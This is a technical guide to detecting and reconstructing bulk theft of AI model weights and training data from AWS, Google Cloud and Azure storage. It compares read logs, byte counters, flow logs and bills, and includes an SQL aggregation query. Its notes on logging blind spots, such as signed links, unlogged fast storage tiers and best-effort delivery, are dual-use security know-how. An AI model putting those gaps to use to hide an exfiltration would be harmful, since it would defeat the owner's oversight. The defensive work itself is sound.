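# Detecting bulk theft of model weights and training data from cloud storage

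## What is stored, and what traces a theft leaves

A trained AI model is stored as a set of very large files containing its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with these files and enough suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. AI companies commonly keep the files in storage rented from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, often alongside their training data (the text, images and video from which a model learns). Someone with a stolen credential can copy both over the network. This unauthorised copying of data to a place its owner does not control is called exfiltration.

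Intruders have accessed datasets at AI companies. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for others, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder accessed internal datasets in July. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that intruders accessed billing records and datasets at Fireworks, which runs models for other companies.

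### Objects, buckets and principals

Object storage is a cloud service that keeps files in named containers. AWS's introduction to Amazon's version, *What is Amazon S3?*, defines an object as a file together with its descriptive metadata, a bucket as the container, and a key as the object's name within the bucket. To retrieve an object, a program sends a web request that names the bucket and key, and the service sends back the bytes. An object in S3 can be as large as 50 TB, according to AWS, so even the biggest model would fit in one, although developers usually split a model across many objects.

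Each request is made under an identity called the principal, which may be a human user, a service account that belongs to a program, or a role. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. Buckets are private by default, so a read succeeds only if the owner has granted permission, either in rules for that principal or in a bucket policy, which is a set of rules for the bucket itself.

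A thief needs the credential of a principal that can already read the weights, or the power to change permissions. The difference matters to an investigator because changing permissions produces a management event (a record of a change to settings) and an ordinary read does not. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose limiting the number of people who can reach model weights on their own authority, and moving everyday development onto interfaces that the company can harden. Limiting access this way leaves fewer credentials worth stealing and fewer people for investigators to rule out after a theft.

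People can also read an object without a credential of their own by using a signed link, a web address that lets anyone who holds it read the object until the link expires. Engineers use such links to give a file to a partner or a program. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* explains that a link has the permissions of whoever created it, works repeatedly, and can last up to seven days, though it normally stops working earlier if the owner revokes the credential behind it. Because the request runs on the creator's credentials, the principal in the record may be someone who never made the read, and the network address of the request becomes the better clue for an investigator. An owner can guard against much of this with an AWS bucket policy that refuses all requests from outside a chosen network, including those that use a signed link.

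### Why the files are there, and why a copy removes nothing

Google Cloud's *Overview of storage services for AI and ML workloads in AI Hypercomputer* recommends object storage for training datasets, stored weights and some kinds of checkpoint because of its capacity, throughput and price. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, usually split across many large files. Object storage can hold exabytes of data (an exabyte is a million terabytes). When a company starts another machine to serve a model to users, that machine first downloads the weights from the same storage.

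All this makes the buckets busy. Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025) describes OpenAI reading training data from Azure's object storage for thousands of processors at once and writing a checkpoint back every several minutes, with throughput of 10 terabits per second. At that rate, transferring 2 TB takes under two seconds. Microsoft has also shown a single storage account serving reads at more than 50 terabits per second. A thief's copy of a large model, though a big transfer for an office network, is small next to a training cluster's normal traffic.

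Copying an object does not change its key, size, version or last-modified date. If nobody has done anything else in between, a listing of the bucket from the day after a theft matches the listing from the day before. Some services can also record a last-access time, which *Supercharging OpenAI Training with Azure Blob Storage* (Vallery and Devaraju, 2024) lists as a basis for rules on how long to keep checkpoints. But this is a single date that does not identify who read the object, and a later ordinary read replaces it. The evidence therefore has to come from records of requests and traffic. Providers keep some of these records by default, but others exist only if the company turned them on before the theft.

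### How much there is to take

The size of a set of weights follows from two numbers:

**size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter**

Parameters here are the individual weights. Many developers store each one in BF16, a 16-bit (2-byte) format. A checkpoint with one trillion parameters in this format takes up 2 TB, and it will serve as the standard example of a theft. The size is realistic, since SGLang's deployment guide *Ling 2.5 1T* covers a published model with a trillion parameters in BF16.

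Developers' figures for the memory needed to run a model provide a rough check on the formula. For a model with 123 billion parameters, the formula gives 246 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, and Mistral AI's *Model weights* lists a minimum of 250 GB of GPU memory. For the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo, the formula gives 24 GB at 2 bytes per parameter and 12 GB at 1 byte, and the listed minimums are 28 GB and 16 GB. Some excess is expected, since memory has to hold more than the weights while the model runs.

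Companies also store checkpoints from which training can resume. Besides the weights, these hold the optimiser's working values (running averages that steer the next update), which can make a checkpoint several times larger than the weights alone. The same trillion-parameter model stored at 1 byte per parameter takes only 1 TB. Recognising a stolen model by its volume therefore requires knowing which of these versions are in the bucket.

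A program downloading all 2 TB will usually make many ranged reads at once, each requesting one part of an object. AWS's *Performance guidelines for Amazon S3* recommends this for speed, and because a program can retry a small part quickly after an interruption. NVIDIA (2026) measured up to nine times the speed of a single stream for a 128 GiB object in its own storage software. For downloads to machines in the same region, AWS's *Horizontal Scaling and Request Parallelization for High Throughput* suggests parts of 8 to 16 MB. At those sizes, downloading the example checkpoint takes between 125,000 and 250,000 requests.

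Stealing or legitimately loading a single model can therefore add more than 100,000 entries to a read log (any record of requests to read individual stored objects), so the number of requests alone is weak evidence of theft. An investigator has to group the entries by object and add up the bytes, allowing for retries, which fetch the same part twice and push the total above the size of the file.

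Vallery and Devaraju put raw training files at kilobytes to megabytes each, and their example dataset is a folder of files numbered up to a billion. If the average file is 100 KB (an assumption for the arithmetic only), 2 TB of training data is 20 million objects. Each object needs at least one request, so copying the data takes 80 to 160 times as many requests as copying the checkpoint. Companies do pack prepared data into larger files, which reduces the number of requests.

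Model weights and training data also differ in how useful a partial copy is. A checkpoint with a third of its files missing will not run as it stands, so an investigator wants to know whether the thief obtained every part of one version. A tenth of a dataset is still usable, so for training data the investigator wants to know which files were taken, and perhaps whose data was in them.

### Three routes out of the bucket

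Egress means data leaving a defined boundary, which could be the bucket, the company's network, the region or the provider. The term is of little use unless the writer specifies which one. Every theft takes data out of the bucket, but whether the data also crosses the other boundaries depends on where the copy goes.

The simplest case is a download to the internet. A computer outside the provider presents a stolen credential or a signed link, and the storage service sends it the objects directly, so the data leaves the provider and need not pass through any network the company runs.

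A copy to another customer's account at the same provider can stay on the provider's network. The storage service can do the copying itself. In the replication procedure that Vallery and Devaraju describe, the destination's servers use a signed link to fetch the bytes directly from the source. OpenAI has ordinary reasons to do this, and Microsoft mentions storage-to-storage copies between regions and between tenants (separate customer organisations on Azure). The copy alone is therefore not evidence of theft, and someone has to check who owns the destination. MITRE's *Transfer Data to Cloud Account* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, warns that a defender who monitors large transfers to the outside may not be watching for transfers between accounts at the same provider. Its examples include the group Storm-0501, which copied victims' data to its own infrastructure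 with AzCopy, a standard Azure copying tool.

A thief can also read the weights from a compromised machine inside the company's network. Training and serving machines already have permission to read the weights, and their requests come from the usual principal and address. The copied weights are still inside the company, so the thief must then transfer them to the internet or to another account. That transfer is often more conspicuous than the read.

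The address in a read log can help to separate these cases. In Google's audit logs, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, a caller on the internet appears with a public address. A machine of the company's own with no external address appears with its internal one, and a similar machine belonging to another organisation appears only as a generic placeholder. That placeholder on a read of model weights deserves an explanation. (A cloud machine that does have an external address appears under it, whoever the owner is, so a public address does not prove that the bytes left the provider.)

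Five kinds of record can help reveal a theft: read logs, management events (described earlier), storage metrics, flow logs and bills. Storage metrics are running totals of requests and bytes for a bucket. A flow log records which network addresses exchanged traffic and how many bytes, but not the content. Bills are the least detailed of the five, but every customer gets them. Each entry in the table applies only if the record exists, and some records are off by default. Google, for example, always writes management events but leaves most read logs off until the customer enables them.

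| Record | Download to the internet | Copy to another customer's account | Read by a compromised machine inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management events | A new key or permission, if the thief created one | A changed bucket policy, if the copy depended on one | Usually none, as the machine already has permission |
| Read logs | Requests for each object, with principal and outside address | Requests for each object, with the principal whose permission the copy used | Requests for each object, under the machine's normal principal and address |
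| Storage metrics | A rise in requests and bytes | A rise in requests, and in bytes if the metric includes copies inside the provider | A rise in requests and bytes, perhaps lost among normal reads |
| Flow logs | Normally nothing, as the traffic bypasses the company's network | Normally nothing, for the same reason | Bytes from storage to the machine, and from the machine onward |
| Bills | Charges for internet transfer and for requests | Charges for requests, with little or nothing for transfer within a region | Little for the first leg, more if the second leads to the internet |

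MITRE's *Cross-Platform Detection of Data Transfer to Cloud Account* (2025) lists bucket-policy changes and flow logs among the sources for detecting a transfer to another account. Flow logs can help only when the data passes through a network that the company runs. When the storage service makes the copy itself, the data doesn't cross that network, so the investigator should check the source bucket's read log instead.

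Bills cover every route for copying data, but in little detail. AWS advises customers to read from machines in the same region as the bucket, partly to save on transfer charges. A thief's copy within the region also incurs lower charges, so a flat bill is weak evidence that no theft occurred. A sudden rise is worth investigating, but AWS aggregates its usage reports by bucket. A bucket may hold thousands of objects, and the reports don't identify which ones account for the rise.

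Providers also sell services that automatically check existing records for suspicious behaviour. According to AWS's *Logging and monitoring in Amazon S3*, Amazon's GuardDuty analyses management events and, through an added protection for storage, records of reads. Its findings about a bucket are limited by the events it receives.

### Noticing a theft and reconstructing one

A record that helps detect a theft in progress may be nearly useless for reconstructing it afterwards, and vice versa.

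Detection has to be quick, but it need not be precise. A few metrics per bucket are enough if they arrive within minutes and someone has decided what level is abnormal. Each of Amazon's alarms, for example, monitors a single metric and sends a notification when it has stayed past a threshold for a set number of periods. If such an alarm goes off after 500 GB of the example checkpoint has been copied, the company may be able to stop the theft of the remaining 1.5 TB. But the company cannot tell from the alarm alone which quarter of the checkpoint the thief has, or whether the 500 GB came from the checkpoint at all.

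Reconstructing a theft can take weeks, but it requires detailed and complete records. The investigator needs the principal, the time, the key and version of each object, and the number of bytes read. A full read log provides most of these details even if nobody opens it until a month later, though by then it is too late to stop the theft. A list of the bucket's contents also helps. AWS offers a daily or weekly inventory that includes the size of every object, which lets the investigator compare the bytes read with the bytes stored.

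In the Fireworks case, fifteen days passed between the company detecting an intrusion and one affected customer having a confirmed list of its compromised data. Fireworks detected the intrusion, its second, on 24 October, the day the attacker reached its development machines, according to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, which also reports the loss of dataset fragments and unfinished model weights. The customer, Notion, did not have its list until 8 November, according to the timeline in UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026).

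There are three views on what a company should rely on. One is that it should log every read of every bucket that holds weights or training data, because only a read log connects a principal to the object it read. Another is that it should count outgoing bytes and compare independent totals, because a 2 TB copy has to cross some network and a gap between two counts can expose unexplained traffic. The third is that it should limit transfers first, with rules that refuse or slow a bulk copy even when the credential is valid, because an alarm is of little use if the copy finishes before anyone can respond.

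## The case for recording every read

People who favour logging every read argue that an investigator needs the name of each stolen file and the identity that read it. Only a read log records both. An investigator with the storage metrics, flow logs, management events and bills might still not know whether the 2 TB that left a bucket was the company's newest model, an abandoned one or a batch of training videos.

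With a log of every read, an investigator can look up everything a stolen credential was used to read, or every principal that read a given set of weights. Yelp's *S3 server access logs at scale* (2025) describes the company's logging system, which collects terabytes of access records a day, and includes a query for investigating a compromised role. The query returns every bucket the role accessed since the first known sign of trouble, along with the IP addresses the requests came from.

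The cloud providers hold this view too. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* says the first question after an unauthorised download is always "Who did this?", and AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* recommends the company's audit service for recording what people do to individual objects. Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* recommends audit logs in most cases. Microsoft's *Cloud forensics* (Azed, Dreymann and Shiva P, 2025) warns that victims may lose valuable evidence because storage logging is not always on. The providers charge for much of this logging, so they have a financial interest in recommending it. But anyone can check their claim against the record formats they publish, which mostly support it.

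Every log described here is off until the customer enables it. AWS gives all customers a free 90-day activity history, but it omits object reads, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. A company that has never changed its logging settings can therefore look up who created a bucket last month, but not who has read the files in it.

These are the fields an investigator would use in each log:

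| Log | Principal | Address | Object | Bytes sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon CloudTrail data events | `userIdentity` | `sourceIPAddress` | `key`, inside `requestParameters` | `bytesTransferredOut`, when present |
| Amazon S3 server access logs | `requester` | `remote_ip` | `key_name` | `bytes_sent_size` |
| Google Data Access logs | `principalEmail` | `callerIp` | `resourceName` | None as standard |
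| Google usage logs | None | `c_ip` | `cs_object` | `sc_bytes` |
| Azure StorageBlobLogs | `RequesterObjectId`, for some kinds of sign-in | `CallerIpAddress` | `ObjectKey` | `ResponseBodySize` |

### Amazon

CloudTrail, AWS's general audit service, logs activity on individual objects in entries called data events. Customers have to switch these on and pay extra for them, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. An entry includes the user or role, the session, the access key, whether the caller used multi-factor authentication, the network address, the bucket and the object's key. The company can use the access key to identify which credential to revoke. When a principal in another customer's account reads an object, AWS sends the entry to both the reader and the bucket's owner, so the victim of a copy between accounts has a record of it.

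AWS is less clear about whether its logs record bytes transferred. Its guidance on data events lists bytes transferred among the things they do not capture, then adds that the figure "might be available" for some operations, including ordinary reads. AWS publishes a sample read with `bytesTransferredOut` filled in (28,441 bytes), but the sample comes from its service for tabular data, not from an ordinary bucket. AWS's own query for adding up downloads uses this field and reports zero if it finds no values, so missing figures lower an investigator's total without warning. A company can check in advance by downloading a file of known size and confirming that the right number appears in the log.

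CloudTrail leaves out requests with invalid credentials, but S3's server access log includes them. Neither log records requests that the policy on a private network endpoint has refused. These gaps hide some failed attempts from an investigator but no data theft, since a refused request returns no data.

Server access logs are older and cheaper than CloudTrail. AWS charges for storing them but not for delivering them to a bucket. They always have a field for bytes sent, and they also record the object's full size, which CloudTrail omits. However, they give less detail about who made the request. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 1* explains that the log identifies the requesting user or role but not the session, the use of multi-factor authentication or the chain of roles that gave the caller its permissions. When the request comes from another customer's account, the log may contain only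 an account-level identifier.

The usual objection to server access logs is that AWS delivers them on a best-effort basis. Records can arrive late, twice or never, and AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". Yelp's experience is partly reassuring, since fewer than 0.001% of its records arrived more than a couple of days late, with some taking nine days. But that figure doesn't count records that never arrived.

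Occasional lost records matter less in a bulk theft because it generates so many requests. Downloading the example checkpoint in 16 MiB parts takes about 119,000. Even if one record in a thousand went missing, which is far worse than AWS's description of losses as rare, the investigator would still have all but about 120 of them. If a thief takes one small file, however, a single lost record could hide the whole theft. Using CloudTrail would not guarantee a complete record either, because AWS also describes its delivery as best-effort, though entries typically arrive within five minutes instead of a few hours.

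Until this year, AWS could deliver server access logs only as plain text to a bucket in the same account and region. The text is hard to parse. Yelp found that some fields contain whatever the client sent, including stray quotation marks, which broke its parser. Its engineers rewrote the parser so that it always reads the first seven fields, which clients don't control. They also advise investigating empty rows instead of discarding them, since an empty row means the parser failed.

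In June, *Amazon S3 server access logs now deliver to Amazon CloudWatch Logs* (AWS, 2026) announced that customers could send these logs to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. The records arrive with named fields, so customers don't need to write a parser. They can combine records from many accounts and regions, set alarms on them, and keep a mirrored copy to query in SQL. The option is not available in AWS's China and US government regions, and CloudWatch charges for ingesting the records.

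The "instant querying" that AWS promises in the announcement applies only to records that have arrived, and AWS still gives the delivery time as "within a few hours" for both routes. The new route therefore makes server access logs much easier to use in an investigation, but only slightly better for catching a theft in progress.

### Google

Google uses two logs to record what Amazon puts in a single entry. Its Data Access logs contain the principal, address and object, while its usage logs contain the address, object and number of bytes. An investigator needs both to work out how much a named principal downloaded.

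Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* lists the operations that produce a Data Access entry. Reads fall under the DATA_READ sub-type, which covers fetching an object's data or metadata and listing a bucket's contents. Practitioners disagree about how well an investigator can tell a download from a metadata lookup. Copying from one bucket to another produces two entries, one for the read and one for the write. If the copy is made with a rewrite operation, the read entry includes the destination bucket, so an investigator can see where the data went as well as who took it.

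Google says its Data Access logs do not cover reads of public objects. Weights should never be public, but someone could expose them by mistake, and a thief with enough privileges could do so deliberately. Google always records the permission change as a management event, so an investigator can find out when the bucket became public and then check the usage logs, which do include public reads.

Google also removes the principal and the address from log entries when a signed-in user downloads an object through a browser outside Google's management console. Google suggests usage logs for this case too. They record the address, the object and the number of bytes, but they have no identity field. To identify the person, an investigator has to match the address and time against another source, such as the company's sign-in records. A company can avoid the problem by having staff download weights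 through the console or command-line tools.

Usage logs arrive hourly as files, usually about 15 minutes after the hour ends. Customers enable them bucket by bucket, whereas Data Access logs apply to every bucket in a project (Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources). The usage log's `sc_bytes` field gives the bytes sent in each response, so adding up the values for an IP address gives the total sent to it.

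On Google Cloud, an investigator with the ordinary Logs Viewer role can see management events but not Data Access logs in their default location, and could wrongly conclude that the company never enabled them. Seeing them requires the Private Logs Viewer role, so it makes sense to grant that role to the response team before an incident.

A Google customer can also attach up to four custom labels to each request, such as a job number or a reason for access, and Google will copy them into the audit entry. If every training job labels its reads, an investigator can quickly account for most of the traffic and concentrate on the rest. The client supplies the labels, though, so a label can't prove that a suspicious read was legitimate.

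### Microsoft

Azure's equivalent is a table called StorageBlobLogs. (Azure calls an object a blob and a bucket a container.) Each row records the caller's IP address, the object, the operation, the response size and the client program's user-agent string, which includes the names of standard tools such as AzCopy. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* includes a short query that adds up `ResponseBodySize` for each container.

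How well the log identifies a caller depends on how the caller signed in. With Microsoft Entra ID, Azure's identity service, the entry contains a unique identifier for the user or program. Azure also accepts signed links and account keys, which are shared secrets that open everything in a storage account, but neither identifies an individual. In those cases, an investigator has the caller's IP address and client program to go on, plus one further piece of evidence if the caller used a signed link.

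Azure logs a SHA-256 hash of a signed link's signature instead of the link itself. The hash is a fixed-length fingerprint from which nobody can recover the original signature. A company that keeps a register of the links it issues can hash each signature and look for a match to find out which recipient's link the thief used. Without a register, the company can still use the hash to group all the reads made with one link. Azed and colleagues point out that this works even when the reads come from different addresses.

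Azure logs the use of an ordinary signed link but not its creation. Links that depend on an Entra identity are easier to trace, because creating one requires a key, and Azure logs who requested that key. Microsoft recommends moving to Entra ID and blocking account keys and the links that depend on them. This seems clearly right for buckets that hold weights, since otherwise the log may not show who read the weights.

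Azed and colleagues also describe a logging quirk that could mislead an investigator. When someone uses an account key in Storage Explorer, Microsoft's desktop tool, the log shows the first requests, which list the containers and their contents, under the account key but the downloads under a signed link. An investigator who looks only at the downloads would search for a leaked link, when the thief has the account key and can make more links at will. Checking the earlier listing requests avoids this mistake. If they show an account key, the company has to replace the key, which also cancels every link that depends on it.

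The same article demonstrates why management events are not enough. In a staged attack, an intruder uses the compromised account of a user called Bob to give storage permissions to a second account, Hacker2. Azure's management log records the grant, but from that an investigator could tell only that Hacker2 could have read the files. StorageBlobLogs records that Hacker2 read three of them.

### Storage built for training

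Companies often train from storage that is faster than an ordinary bucket, and an older logging set-up may not cover it. Amazon's version, S3 Express One Zone, keeps objects in a single data-centre zone for speed. It launched without logging of reads, but AWS announced in July 2024 that data events now cover it (*Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events*, 2024).

An existing CloudTrail log may not cover reads from fast buckets, because AWS treats the objects in them as a separate resource type. A company that configured CloudTrail for ordinary S3 objects and later moved its checkpoints to a fast bucket would have no record of reads from the new location until someone added the new type. AWS's *How is S3 Express One Zone different?* lists server access logs among the features the fast class lacks. That page predates the 2024 change and is now wrong about CloudTrail, so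 it may also be out of date about server access logs. A company should check before relying on them for these buckets.

Google's Anywhere Cache keeps copies of frequently read objects near the machines that use them. Google's list of audited operations includes creating, pausing and disabling a cache, as well as fetching an object's data, but it doesn't distinguish reads served from the cache, so it is unclear whether those reads are logged. The simplest way to find out is to read a test object through the cache twice and count the log entries. The same test is worth running on any provider's fast storage tier before putting weights there.

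### One record, field by field

AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* gives a complete server access record for an ordinary bucket. The most useful fields are these:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `request_time` | 2026-04-29T14:32:16.000Z | When S3 received the request, in UTC |
| `requester` | arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/DataAnalystRole | The principal, here a role in account 123456789012 |
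| `remote_ip` | 203.0.113.45 | The caller's apparent address |
| `source_region` | us-east-1 | The AWS region the request came from, if AWS can tell |
| `operation` | REST.GET.OBJECT | A read of an object |
| `bucket_name` | my-data-bucket | The bucket |
| `key_name` | reports/2026/quarterly-summary.parquet | The object |
| `version_id` | null | The object's version, if the request involved one |
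| `http_status` | 200 | Success, with the whole object requested |
| `bytes_sent_size` | 1048576 | Bytes sent in the response |
| `object_size` | 1048576 | Size of the whole object |
| `total_duration` | 45 | Milliseconds from receiving the request to sending the last byte |
| `authentication_type` | AuthHeader | How the caller proved its identity |
| `user_agent` | aws-sdk-java/2.20.0 | The client program's description of itself |
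| `request_id` | 3E57427F33A59F07 | A unique identifier for the request |

An analyst's role read a full 1 MiB report in 45 milliseconds from a machine inside AWS's us-east-1 region. The record does not identify the person or program using the role. To find that out, the investigator would look up the same read in CloudTrail, which records the session.

Some of these values would look different in a theft. The `source_region` is null for a download to a computer outside AWS, but also for requests over some private connections, so a null value is only a reason to check the address. A read through a signed link has `QueryString` instead of `AuthHeader`, and the `requester` is whoever created the link. The `user_agent` is the least reliable field because the client can set it to anything.

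For one part of a checkpoint file, the record would show status 206, meaning the server sent part of the object. With 16 MiB parts and 50 GB files, `bytes_sent_size` would be 16,777,216 and `object_size` would be 50,000,000,000. The record does not include the part's position in the file. If the parts add up to 50 GB, the thief probably has the whole file, but the same total could come from fetching half of it twice. The number and timing of requests can help an investigator tell these cases apart, since a program that works through a file once leaves an even run of parts with few repeats.

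The two logs also record different times for the same request. Server access logs give the time S3 received it, while CloudTrail gives the time it finished, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. For a small part, the difference is milliseconds. If a program fetches a 50 GB file in a single slow request, the times could be an hour apart, so an investigator should match entries by request identifier rather than by time.

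### Adding up bytes by principal and hour

A single record means little because reading a checkpoint produces 119,000 of them, so the investigator adds them up. This query totals the records for one day, using the field names from the sample record. The table and bucket names are placeholders.

```sql
SELECT requester,
       date_trunc('hour', request_time) AS hour,
       COUNT(*) AS requests,
       COUNT(DISTINCT key_name) AS objects,
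       SUM(bytes_sent_size) / 1e9 AS gigabytes
FROM (
    SELECT DISTINCT request_id, requester, request_time,
           key_name, bytes_sent_size
    FROM access_logs
    WHERE bucket_name = 'model-weights'
      AND operation = 'REST.GET.OBJECT'
      AND http_status IN (200, 206)
      AND request_time >= TIMESTAMP '2026-05-15 00:00:00 UTC'
      AND request_time <  TIMESTAMP '2026-05-16 00:00:00 UTC'
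)
GROUP BY requester, date_trunc('hour', request_time)
ORDER BY gigabytes DESC;
```

The inner part selects successful reads of the bucket and drops duplicates, which matters because AWS sometimes delivers the same record twice. The outer part sorts the reads by principal and hour, then counts the requests and the separate objects and adds up the bytes. Suppose the checkpoint consists of 40 files of 50 GB each. The top of the result might look like this (the figures are invented):

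| Requester | Hour | Requests | Objects | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving role | 01:00 | 357,720 | 40 | 6,000 |
| Analyst role | 01:00 | 77,506 | 26 | 1,300 |
| Analyst role | 02:00 | 41,734 | 14 | 700 |

The serving role moved the most data, which is probably fine because three machines each loaded the 2 TB model. The analyst role is more worrying. It read 26 files in one hour and 14 in the next, for a total of 2,000 GB, the size of one complete checkpoint. Neither hour's reads add up to a whole model, so running the query over longer periods would also help. A second query, grouped by object, would show whether the 14 files were different from the first 26.

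The query needs adjusting for some routes. If the thief used a signed link, the investigator should also group by `remote_ip` to separate the thief's reads from the link creator's own. Copies made by the storage service itself have a different operation name, so the filter has to include that name too. An investigator who uses CloudTrail instead has to make the same change, because AWS's sample query for data volume counts only plain reads and uploads.

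On Azure, the equivalent is a sum of `ResponseBodySize` by `RequesterObjectId` and hour. Google Cloud requires an extra step because its byte counts and principals are in separate logs. The investigator can match entries by object, address and time, but this will be hard when many parts of one file are fetched in the same second. It is safer to add up the bytes for each address first and then look up which principals used that address.

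### What it costs

The main objection to logging every read is the price. AWS currently charges $1 per million data events, so a training run that makes a billion reads a day would cost $1,000 a day to log, or $365,000 a year.

Reading data in 16 MiB parts for a full day, at the 10 terabits per second that Microsoft reports for OpenAI's storage, would take about 6.4 billion requests. Logging them would cost $6,400 at AWS's price. Reading the same data in smaller parts would cost more to log, because AWS charges per event, not per byte.

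Costs continue after the logs are delivered. AWS's sample data event is about 1,500 characters long, so a billion events a day take up about 1.5 TB before compression. AWS's query service charges $5 per terabyte scanned, so searching a day's records once costs at most $7.50. Sending everything to a separate security-monitoring product can cost much more, because many charge for the data they take in.

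In November 2025, AWS began selling summaries that combine data events into five-minute totals, at $0.30 per million events (AWS, 2025). Customers pay this on top of the ordinary charge, so the summaries save them work but don't lower their bill.

Yelp chose server access logs over data events because data events could cost orders of magnitude more. Its engineers convert each day's logs into a compressed format, which cuts their size by 85% and the number of files by 99.99%. Yelp is not an AI company, but its results show that a company can log reads across a very large amount of storage at a manageable price if it accepts a delay of some hours and less information about who made each read.

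Cost is a weak objection to logging reads of the weights. One download of the 2 TB checkpoint produces 119,000 records, which cost about 12 cents. Even if a thousand serving machines each loaded the model every day, logging all of their reads would cost about $119 a day, a tiny fraction of the cost of the machines. Nearly all of the logging expense comes from training data.

A natural way to limit the cost of logging is to log only the sensitive buckets. AWS lets customers choose which data events to record by bucket, operation type or object name prefix. Google's Data Access logs cover a whole project, so a company would keep its weights in a separate project or enable usage logs on the chosen buckets. Azure charges for taking records into its analysis service. For companies that expect to search only occasionally, Microsoft suggests exporting the logs to ordinary storage and querying them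 there, which is cheaper.

ramimac.me's *A Guide to S3 Logging* (2023), written for security engineers, develops this into a policy. It recommends the free server access logs for every bucket that is not public, and paid data events only for buckets of reasonable volume where the company wants to detect unauthorised reads. The guide is scathing about advice to "turn it all on", which in its view ignores the real costs and the work of putting the records to use.

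Selective logging relies on the company knowing where its weights are. Engineers copy checkpoints to other buckets for testing, and a copy in a bucket that nobody marked as sensitive produces no data events when someone reads it. The guide recommends creating all buckets from a shared template that turns on server access logs by default, so that there is still some record of who read a forgotten copy.

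Recording every read is harder for training data. Intruders at both Hugging Face and Fireworks reached datasets, so a company that logs only reads of its finished weights may miss what thieves take. Packing small files into larger ones lowers the cost of logging. If data events still cost too much for a busy bucket, the guide recommends a small program that checks the server access logs as AWS delivers them. This costs far less, but the company would learn of a theft some hours late, and a 2 TB download can finish well within that time.

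## The case for counting the bytes that leave

Downloading the example checkpoint adds about 119,000 entries to a read log, but on a byte counter it appears as a rise in a single number, often within minutes. People who favour counting bytes accept that they can't tell from the count who read which file, because the rise may appear while the copy is still running.

The main argument made by people who favor counting outbound bytes is that the files are large. A stolen customer database may be only a few gigabytes, which is easy to overlook in a company's normal traffic, but a 2 TB checkpoint is much harder to miss. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, also expect the volume of data to make weights harder to steal than individual customers' records.

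The traffic leaving machines that run a model is also fairly predictable, because most of it is answers to users. Brown and colleagues assume that the average user of a text-only service generates 10 pages of 500 words a day. At about 6 bytes a word, a million such users would receive 30 GB a day, so the 2 TB example checkpoint is as large as 67 days of answers. Real services send more, since streamed text comes wrapped in formatting and coding agents write far more than 10 pages. Even at ten times the volume, the checkpoint is as large as nearly a week's traffic. The argument is weaker for services that send pictures or video, since one 1 MB image per user each day would add a terabyte a day.

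Byte counts may also exist where nobody switched on read logs. Microsoft collects its standard metrics every minute without any configuration, so an Azure customer with no read logs can still see how much data left a storage account. AWS says an investigator can request a usage report after the event and choose the period and type of usage it covers.

### What each counter measures

These counters differ in which boundary they measure and how precisely they locate the traffic, but none of them identifies a principal or an object.

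| Counter | Boundary | Time resolution | Most specific detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 `BytesDownloaded` | Bucket | 1 minute | Bucket, or a chosen group of objects |
| Google `sent_bytes_count` | Bucket | 1 minute | Bucket |
| Azure `Egress` | Storage account | 1 minute | Account, type of operation and type of sign-in |
| AWS gateway `BytesOutToDestination` | Company's network | 1 minute | Gateway |
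| AWS flow logs | Each machine's network connection | 1 or 10 minutes | Machine and the address at the other end |
| Google flow logs | Each machine's network connection | 5 seconds to 15 minutes | Machine and the address at the other end |
| AWS usage report | Bucket, split by destination | 1 hour | Bucket and type of operation |

### Counting at the bucket

Amazon's `BytesDownloaded` metric counts the bytes a bucket sends in response to requests, according to AWS's *Metrics and dimensions*. It includes downloads to the internet and reads by the customer's own machines. The metric is off until the customer sets it up. AWS's *CloudWatch metrics configurations* says a customer can create up to 1,000 configurations per bucket, each limited to objects that share a name prefix, a tag or an access point (a named entrance to the bucket). A customer that stores weights and evaluation results in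 the same bucket can therefore count downloads of the weights separately.

AWS added per-minute request metrics for its fast storage class in March (AWS, *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports request metrics in Amazon CloudWatch*, 2026). They are a useful check on the read logs for that class.

Google Cloud samples the bytes sent from each bucket every 60 seconds. It also publishes separate regional figures for data going to other Google services and data going to the internet. This split would help an investigator narrow down where a copy went, but Google totals the figures by project and location, so if the weights share a project with a busy public website, the website's traffic will dominate the internet figure.

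Microsoft says Azure's `Egress` metric includes both data sent to outside computers and data that stays within Azure, so it doesn't match the bill. Customers can split it by type of operation and by type of sign-in. If a company has moved all its staff and programs to Microsoft's identity service, any large volume of egress under an account key or signed link needs an explanation.

### Counting at the edge of the company's network

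On AWS, machines without public addresses usually reach the internet through a shared exit called a NAT gateway. AWS's *NAT gateway metrics and dimensions* describes a count of the bytes each gateway sends out and the highest 10-second rate within each minute. The figures arrive at one-minute intervals, according to AWS's *View NAT gateway CloudWatch metrics*.

A gateway counter is useful when a compromised machine inside the network reads the weights and sends them out. It doesn't count a download straight from the bucket to an outside computer. It also doesn't show which machine behind the gateway sent the data, so an investigator needs flow logs to find out.

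Each AWS flow record covers up to 10 minutes of traffic by default, or one minute if the customer chooses. AWS's *Flow log records* gives typical delivery times of 5 minutes to CloudWatch and 10 minutes to a bucket. Optional fields identify the AWS service at either end, such as S3, and the path the traffic took out of the network.

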